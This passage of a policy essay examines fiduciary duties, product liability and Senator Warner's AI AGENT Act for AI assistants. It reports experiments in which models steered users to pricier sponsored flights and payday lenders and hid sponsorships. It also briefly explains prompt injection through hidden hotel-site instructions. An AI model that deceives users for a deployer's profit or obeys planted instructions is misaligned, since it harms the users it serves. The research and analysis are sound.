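Schneier's proposal contains no such trade, and the fiduciary idea hasn't made Schneier himself complacent. In the 2023 talk he asked for other laws and public AI models alongside the duty. In his 2025 talk, which doesn't include the duty, he added power to his reasons for worrying about AI. He said that people sometimes have to entrust themselves to a company because there is no viable alternative. This is close to Khan and Pozen's diagnosis, and he has since called for breaking up the tech monopolies.

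But Khan and Pozen are worried about politics, because a legislature may pass the mildest item on his list and consider the matter closed. There is little evidence on whether this happens, because Congress hasn't passed any of the items. The Data Care Act failed, and Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, observes that rival proposals to make large platforms open up to competitors failed too, so the passage of one can't have blocked the other. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act combines the two approaches. It would impose fiduciary duties on AI agents and require large platforms to admit agents that users bring from elsewhere.

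Lange responds to the objection by making a narrower claim than Balkin does. He applies fiduciary duties to assistants that people use over long periods, rather than to digital platforms in general, and presents his account as a complement to competition policy. That seems right, since a monopolist's assistant could be loyal and still be overpriced, and its users would still have no alternative.

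Khan and Pozen also doubt that the fiduciary label would help a law survive a First Amendment challenge, which was one of Balkin's main reasons for using it. They call this benefit "probably chimerical" given the Supreme Court's recent free speech decisions. The doubt matters more for Schneier's proposal than for Balkin's, because a duty that covers an assistant's recommendations regulates what the assistant tells people as well as what the company does with data. Goodman thinks Warner's draft avoids the most serious constitutional arguments by keeping to commerce. A ban on airline kickbacks would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on slanted answers about politics, though Schneier worries about both.

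### What does loyalty require when the user's wishes are unclear?

Even a company that sincerely wants its assistant to be loyal has to work out what the user wants. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, discusses an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. He points out that the user hasn't said which platform to use, what the agent may sell, which customers it may target or how it may market to them.

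Human agents face the same problem, and agency law requires them to interpret instructions reasonably, by inferring what the client wants done, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests applying this to AI through an overarching duty of loyalty, perhaps combined with training that leaves the agent uncertain about the user's goals, so that it is more likely to check with the user. But a user who has to approve every step may gain little by delegating the job.

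A user's wishes can also conflict. Goodman notes that shoppers care about price, quality, status, ethics and looks, and an agent may have to infer how much each matters to a particular person. She warns that a plausible but mistaken inference may be hard to tell from self-preferencing, where the agent favors its owner's products. If a shopper wants cheap but reliable batteries and Amazon's assistant picks Amazon's own, she can't tell from the purchase whether it misjudged what she wanted or served its owner.

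Fiduciary law partly answers this objection by forbidding conflicts of interest instead of requiring proof of a bad motive. If an AI company may not take commissions from airlines, nobody has to work out whether a commission influenced a particular recommendation. Because the duty falls on the company, a court can also read its airline contracts and training objectives without having to find out what the AI system "knows", which Kolt says is an open scientific question. A ban works less well for Amazon, which will always have an interest in selling its own batteries. Evidence of favouritism would have to come from many purchases, since honest mistakes should sometimes favour other brands.

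*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* proposes that designers study the setting in which the system will work, identify the people it serves and assess their best interests before designing for loyalty and care. This procedure gives an auditor something to examine, but it still requires designers to assess people's best interests, which is the hard part.

A fiduciary duty is hardest to apply when people want things that are bad for them. Erickson imagines a user who asks for the best vape. An assistant bound to act in her best interests might refuse, which would treat an adult like a child. He thinks a fiduciary should refuse egregious requests but otherwise inform and warn, as a good adviser would. His considerations for drawing the line include how severe and how likely the harm is. He admits that this leaves much to judgment, and that ideas of a person's best interest differ between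 countries such as Germany and Nigeria.

Companies could also use their users' welfare as an excuse. A company that wanted to withdraw an expensive feature could say the feature was bad for people. Lange would require companies to give special justification for changes that rest mainly on their own view of what is good for users, and to offer alternatives where possible.

These problems limit what a duty of loyalty can settle, but they hardly affect the case that worries Schneier most. Even if a traveller's wishes are vague, it is safe to assume she doesn't want to pay more so that an AI company can collect a commission. The objection is a good reason to start with clear prohibitions, such as a ban on kickbacks, and to be more cautious about a general duty to promote users' wellbeing.

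### What does the assistant owe to other people?

A fiduciary duty is owed to the user, so it barely covers people the user might harm. Agency law limits this duty, because agents need only follow lawful instructions. Erickson adds that nobody expects a lawyer to help a client commit a crime. An assistant therefore isn't disloyal if it refuses to help with fraud.

Lawful harm is more difficult. Suppose someone tells an agent to book tables at five restaurants and cancel four at the last minute. This suits the user but costs the restaurants money. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that loyalty in agency law gives the client all the benefits of the agent's actions, and that a developer who imposes its own definition of harmlessness can interfere with that. On a strict reading, a company that trained its assistant to refuse the five bookings would wrong its user.

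Erickson's approach is more sensible here because one factor he considers is whether a request affects only the user or other people too. A statute could specify that loyalty never requires an assistant to impose serious costs on others. But the duty gives companies no reason to protect the restaurants, so other laws must protect them. This is another reason for Schneier to want both the duty and safety regulation.

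Two users' interests can also conflict, as when two people bidding for the same house ask the same chatbot how much to offer. Tuch says that conflicting fiduciary obligations typically arise when one fiduciary owes duties to two clients with competing interests, as large financial firms often do. A law firm can turn the second client away, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would face such conflicts constantly. Keeping the conversations separate would stop it from using one bidder's secrets to help the other, but both might still get the same advice. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. For assistants, these conflicts seem harder to resolve than the conflict between users and shareholders, which has dominated the debate.

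### Treating chatbots as products

Some state legislators would avoid questions of loyalty by treating a chatbot as a product and making its provider liable for injuries. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would make providers strictly liable. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, explains that a provider would have to ensure that using its chatbot doesn't injure the user, and would be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers businesses that distribute chatbots as well as those that develop them, so an injured user wouldn't have to work out which was to blame.

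A committee on public safety approved the bill on 19 October by five votes to one, with one member not voting, and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it remained on 17 November. The full Assembly, the Senate and the governor would still have to approve it. A consultant told Giella that other states would follow if one state treated chatbots as products. Illinois had already tried this in February with the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), which used very similar wording. The House sent that bill back to its Rules Committee on 27 March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) page.

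Strict liability is the stronger remedy for physical and psychological injuries. A chatbot might encourage a depressed teenager to harm himself even though its maker tested it carefully and had nothing to gain. The company wouldn't have been disloyal, because it didn't put its own interests first, and it wouldn't have breached a duty of care if its testing was competent. Under A5607, his family could still recover damages by showing that the chatbot caused the injury. A5607 would also make their case easier if the company had trained the chatbot to keep him talking, because they wouldn't need to prove why it did so.

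The hidden commission is the opposite case. A traveller who overpays by $40 for a flight has lost money, but she is unhurt and the chatbot worked as designed. Product liability law generally compensates people for injury and damaged property, and much less readily for a bad bargain. The bill's supporters may want the bill to go further, since the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that helped write the model for it, lists financial scams among the harms that chatbots cause. Even then, the traveller would have to show a loss. Under a duty of loyalty, the undisclosed commission is itself a breach, even if she booked the cheapest flight.

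A5607 contains other rules that overlap with fiduciary duties. It would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, ban their sale and generally limit how long companies keep them to two years. Preventing companies from using chats to target advertisements is also a stated aim of EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), the model for A5607. These rules would achieve much of what Balkin's duties over data would, and they are more specific. But restrictions on chat logs wouldn't clearly prevent an airline from paying to appear in every answer about flights to Rome, because no one would need to consult a log to arrange that.

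The New Jersey bill would also stop providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice. This fits Schneier's complaint that companies encourage people to mistake a service for a friend. It is harder to reconcile with William Marks's argument for fiduciary duties, which is strongest where a company markets its system as a therapist or adviser. Marks would allow that marketing and hold the company to what it promised, while the bill would forbid some of it.

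The technology industry objects that strict liability ignores fault. NetChoice, a trade group, wrote that the Illinois bill would create "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms". It argued that companies should pay only for negligence or fraud, and that the bill didn't clearly define when a provider causes an injury through its chatbot. Any manufacturer could make the first complaint about strict liability. The second is more serious, because what a chatbot writes depends partly on what its user types, and courts would have to decide how much of the resulting harm to attribute to the product. A ban on secret commissions doesn't raise that problem, since the company chooses whether to take the money.

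## Whether assistants favour their makers, and what a legal duty would change

In 2023 Schneier speculated that an airline might pay an AI company for a recommendation. Researchers have since tested a nearly identical case. Most of the models they tried favoured the paying airline, but only after the researchers had told them about the sponsorship and suggested favouring the sponsor.

### What models do when a company nudges them

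Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to a model, suggested giving priority to airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The researchers worded this as a suggestion so that a model could decline. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between one from a sponsoring airline and one at about half the price from an airline that paid nothing. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and drew the sponsors at random each time so that a model's bias towards a particular airline wouldn't distort the result.

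Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

In a second test, the user asked to book with a named airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but models that brought up the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, among the best models on the first test, didn't disclose it 98% of the time, so a model that does well on one measure of loyalty can do badly on another.

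The worst results came from a test in which a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when that was necessary for the user's benefit, which gave the model an easy reason not to promote them. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them, but all the other models in this test recommended them more than 60% of the time.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in May on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models from the original set. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average and the OpenAI models 53%. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rates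 fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models.

Their title attributes the improvement to the table, but the request also tells the model to choose on price. Another version, which asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and no discussion of sponsorship, did almost as well without a table (2.4% for the open-weight models). Naming the criterion probably accounts for most of the effect. That is more useful for flights than for hotels, where a traveller cares about location and noise as well as price. She also has to suspect a problem before she thinks of adding the request. Maier and colleagues didn't try these requests on the payday loans, which the two OpenAI models promoted in all 200 trials, and they doubt that a person in distress is able to compare offers.

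The replication also gives a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. Both studies used another AI model to judge the replies, and Maier and colleagues had three different judges assess the same flight replies. One counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, another 65% and the third 71%. Their results differed even more on whether a reply had concealed the sponsorship. The effect of asking for a table appeared with all three.

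The company's profit had little effect on what the models recommended. When Maier and colleagues raised the commission from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points. When they raised the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000, it changed by about 80 points. The model seems to have followed the operator's suggestion unless the user obviously couldn't afford the sponsored option.

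The experiments show that models obey their deployers, but not that they favour their developers unprompted. Both studies also influenced the models only through prompts. A company could instead train the preference into the model, where nobody reading the prompt would find it. The newest models Wu and colleagues tested were current at the start of 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to serve only the customer, most of them recommended the cheaper flight more often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored one more than 90% of the time. A company that owed its users loyalty would therefore have to test what its assistant did, because an instruction in the system prompt wouldn't be enough to meet the duty.

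### What deployed products do

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March. dfewer describes the terms in *Advertising Will Change AI*, a critical post for the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC. Logged-in adults see ads on the free version and on Go, the cheapest subscription, but not on more expensive plans. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day, but Go users can't, so paying for a subscription doesn't by itself remove the ads.

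ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer, labelled and visibly separated from it. OpenAI says the ads don't influence the answer and that advertisers never see users' chats. It selects ads by the topic of the conversation and may also use past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, add that advertisers bid in an auction that weighs relevance as well as price, and pay per view or per click.

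Other companies had mostly made similar choices by May 2026. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers. Google can place ads above, below or, in some countries, inside its AI search summaries. Anthropic says Claude will carry no ads and no unsolicited product placements. Qiu and Mei knew of no company that had publicly documented an auction for placing sponsored content in the text of an answer.

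If OpenAI keeps its word, an airline's ad in ChatGPT is closer to a paid search result than to the secret kickback Schneier described, because the user can see that somebody paid. His premise is therefore only half established. Models will readily and secretly favour a company over the user if the company instructs them to, but there is no good evidence that the big general-purpose chatbots do so now.

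The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, though. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which people often failed to notice ads that researchers had woven into a chatbot's reply, so a shortage of complaints proves little. dfewer points out that nobody outside OpenAI has a known way to check that answers stay independent, and that the company's advertising principles describe its current approach but don't commit it to keeping that approach.

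Retailers' own assistants may be more likely to favour their makers. Owens and Law report that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. They treat this as a sign of whom Sparky serves. It may be, but the difference could also arise because people already planning a big shop are more likely to use the assistant.

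### The AI AGENT Act

U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reported that he wanted AI agents to operate like fiduciaries. The draft lists specific duties but doesn't use the words "fiduciary" or "best interests", although his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the bill in terms of "best interests".

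The June draft supplies the exact wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced bill matches the draft on all the main points, including the duties, the registration scheme and the penalties.

Half of the bill is about competition. An online platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to let users act through software agents of their choice, on fair terms and with the same access as the users themselves. This revives an approach Warner took in the ACCESS Act of 2019, which DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes as an earlier scheme for designating agents. The other half governs the agents. A "custodial user agent" is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with one of these large platforms on their behalf. Its provider is whoever operates or offers it, so the draft places duties on the deployer and none on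 a developer that only supplies the underlying model.

The draft's central rule forbids an agent from handling a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The rule is somewhat weaker than the ban on trustees' secret profits. Under the draft, an agent that took a commission on the hotel that was best for the user would break the law only if she could reasonably expect it not to take one.

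Other duties go further than Schneier did. The agent would have to:

- use the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person, which amounts to a duty of care;
- keep user data secure, and never use it for advertising, profiling or sale;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- hand its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and only if that agent owes the same duties.

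Users couldn't waive these duties, through terms of service or any other form of consent. On data, this is stricter than the Stanford HAI proposal, which would let users agree to further uses. It would also stop a company from using what its shopping agent learned to sell ads in another part of its business. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

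Before an agent could use a platform's interface, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could accept the provider's own declaration at first, but it or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certified agent would be presumed to comply unless the FTC showed otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from a single provider, but it could get all of it from the industry, so certifiers might compete for business by being lenient.

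The FTC could remove a provider from the register and seek civil penalties, and each affected user would count as a separate violation. A company that overcharged 100,000 travellers would face 100,000 violations. Schneier has asked since 2023 for penalties large enough to change behaviour, and this scheme comes close to providing them.

Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions no such right in the introduced bill. The omission looks deliberate, since another bill in Warner's package, on AI-generated sexual imagery, would let victims sue. The draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, so users could still bring any other claims their state allows.

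The bill has made little progress. The Congressional Record (2026) lists Warner as its only sponsor on the day he introduced it, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 5051 (119th) Congressional Activities*, shows no committee work or amendments. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Warner would then have to reintroduce it.

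### Who owes the duties, and which assistants escape them

Schneier calls it a category error to aim a law at the AI itself, and the draft comes close to doing so. It places the duties on the software agent and requires the provider to maintain "reasonable measures" to make the agent comply. A "pattern or practice" of violations counts against the provider.

This wording creates a problem in the central rule because software doesn't earn commissions. Under a literal reading, a hotel's payment benefits the company, not "the custodial user agent". A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, since otherwise it would forbid almost nothing, and the bans on foreseeable harm and on defying the user's expectations would cover most kickbacks anyway. Still, Congress could fix the wording by adding "or provider".

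The "reasonable measures" standard makes more sense for accidents than for kickbacks. A company can't foresee everything a model will do, so it seems fair to judge it on whether it tested the agent properly and corrected the problems it found. But a company that signs a commission agreement with a hotel chain does so deliberately. Under fiduciary law, taking reasonable steps to prevent the consequences usually wouldn't excuse it, and liability wouldn't depend on a pattern of such conduct. Schneier's version, which puts the duty on the company, handles this case better.

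A chatbot that only gives advice probably falls outside the bill. In Schneier's own example, a traveller asks a chatbot which airline to fly with. If she then books the ticket herself, the chatbot hasn't dealt with any platform on her behalf. ChatGPT might count as a large platform, because the draft's definition includes AI services. OpenAI would then have to admit other companies' agents, but it would still owe its own users no loyalty for ordinary answers. Goodman thinks the bill would require Amazon to make Alexa act in the shopper's interest when Alexa manages purchases on Amazon. The bill wouldn't cover Alexa's answers about which party to vote for.

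Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also doesn't address agents that act by taking control of the user's own browser and clicking through a website as if they were the user. The bill is written for agents that connect through a separate interface, where the platform can check their registration. A provider that wanted to avoid the FTC would have a reason to use the browser instead.

### A hotel that pays the assistant's owner

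An invented example shows what the law would change. A traveller asks an assistant to book her a room for one night through a large travel site. The assistant books a $260 hotel that pays the assistant's owner $40, even though a $200 hotel suits her better on everything she mentioned.

Suppose first that the company owes her no special duty. It keeps the $40 unless someone shows that it misled her. That is possible, because American law already forbids deceptive practices, and Wu and colleagues point to FTC action over rankings that looked objective but depended on payment. A company that never claimed to be impartial would have a better defence. The traveller doesn't know about the $200 hotel or the $40, so she has no reason to complain.

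A disclosure rule would require the company to tell her about the payment. If the notice appears before the booking, she may ask what else is available and save $60. If the agent books on its own and the notice arrives with the receipt, she learns about the conflict of interest too late to avoid it. Either way, the company may keep the payment once it has disclosed it, and it need not mention the $200 hotel. Models in the experiments often failed to disclose sponsorship, so for the rule to work well, the company would have to build the notice into the interface instead of leaving disclosure to the model.

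Under the AI AGENT Act, the booking would be unlawful even with a notice. The company gained at her expense (assuming the courts read "agent" to include the agent's owner), the harm was foreseeable, and she could reasonably expect an agent working for her to pick the better and cheaper room. She couldn't have signed the protection away. But the bill gives her no right to sue for the $60. She could report the company to the FTC, which would have to decide whether one booking was part of a pattern and worth pursuing.

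The result changes if the assistant shows her both hotels and tells her about the $40, and she picks the $260 one because she likes the pool. The assistant has followed her directions, and it is hard to see any detriment to her.

### Proving a breach

The $200 hotel is known to be better in the example, but a real investigator would have to establish that, and Goodman doubts that the tools to do so exist. She reads the draft as calling for reliable records of what an agent did and why. But nobody can yet produce a trustworthy account of an AI agent's reasoning, because the explanation a model writes may not reflect what produced its choice. When several agents deal with each other, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible. She doesn't think these problems defeat the draft, because Congress can advance auditing methods by funding and requiring them.

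The draft requires less than her reading suggests. It requires records of the agent's actions but doesn't mention its reasons. A log of actions would show that the agent booked the $260 hotel, and perhaps that it had looked at the other hotel. That may be enough in a kickback case, since the FTC could get the rest of the evidence from the company's contracts and accounts.

Favouritism without a payment, such as a retailer's assistant choosing the retailer's own brand, leaves no such paper trail. The method Wu and colleagues used could help detect it. An auditor could give an agent the same request hundreds of times, change which seller has a tie to the company, and see whether the agent's choices shift towards that seller. The auditor wouldn't need access to the agent's reasoning. The test should also be more reliable for bookings than for conversation, because no second model has to interpret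 a booking. The auditor would need to be able to change the company's settings, which is a good reason for a regulator or certifier to run the test.

That relies heavily on the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies, and Goodman warns that the FTC may now be less independent than the bill assumes. She worries most about registration. An agency that decides which agents may enter the largest platforms could favour a company with friends in the White House or shut out one without them. It could also do nothing. A right to sue would give users some protection in that case, though most people wouldn't go to court over $60 unless they could sue as a group.

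### Errors and outside manipulation

An assistant can make a bad booking without being disloyal. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets one far more expensive than she expected. The proposed legislation doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user to a purchase, or whether the user, hotel, platform or provider should bear the loss when an agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its authority.

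Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or message so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. The $260 hotel, for example, might pay nobody but hide instructions on its website for AI agents to book it. An agent that did so would be acting against the traveller's expectations, which breaches the draft's central rule, but its provider would have gained nothing and may have taken every reasonable precaution. As with other hacking, the useful questions are whether the provider's security was good enough and who refunds the money.

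The U.S. Senate draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents. Oddly, the group's remit covers harm to businesses and the government but not to users.

Other members of Congress have taken up liability. Senator Josh Hawley promoted a forthcoming bill at a hearing on 30 September that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In October a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. Warner's bill targets deployers instead.
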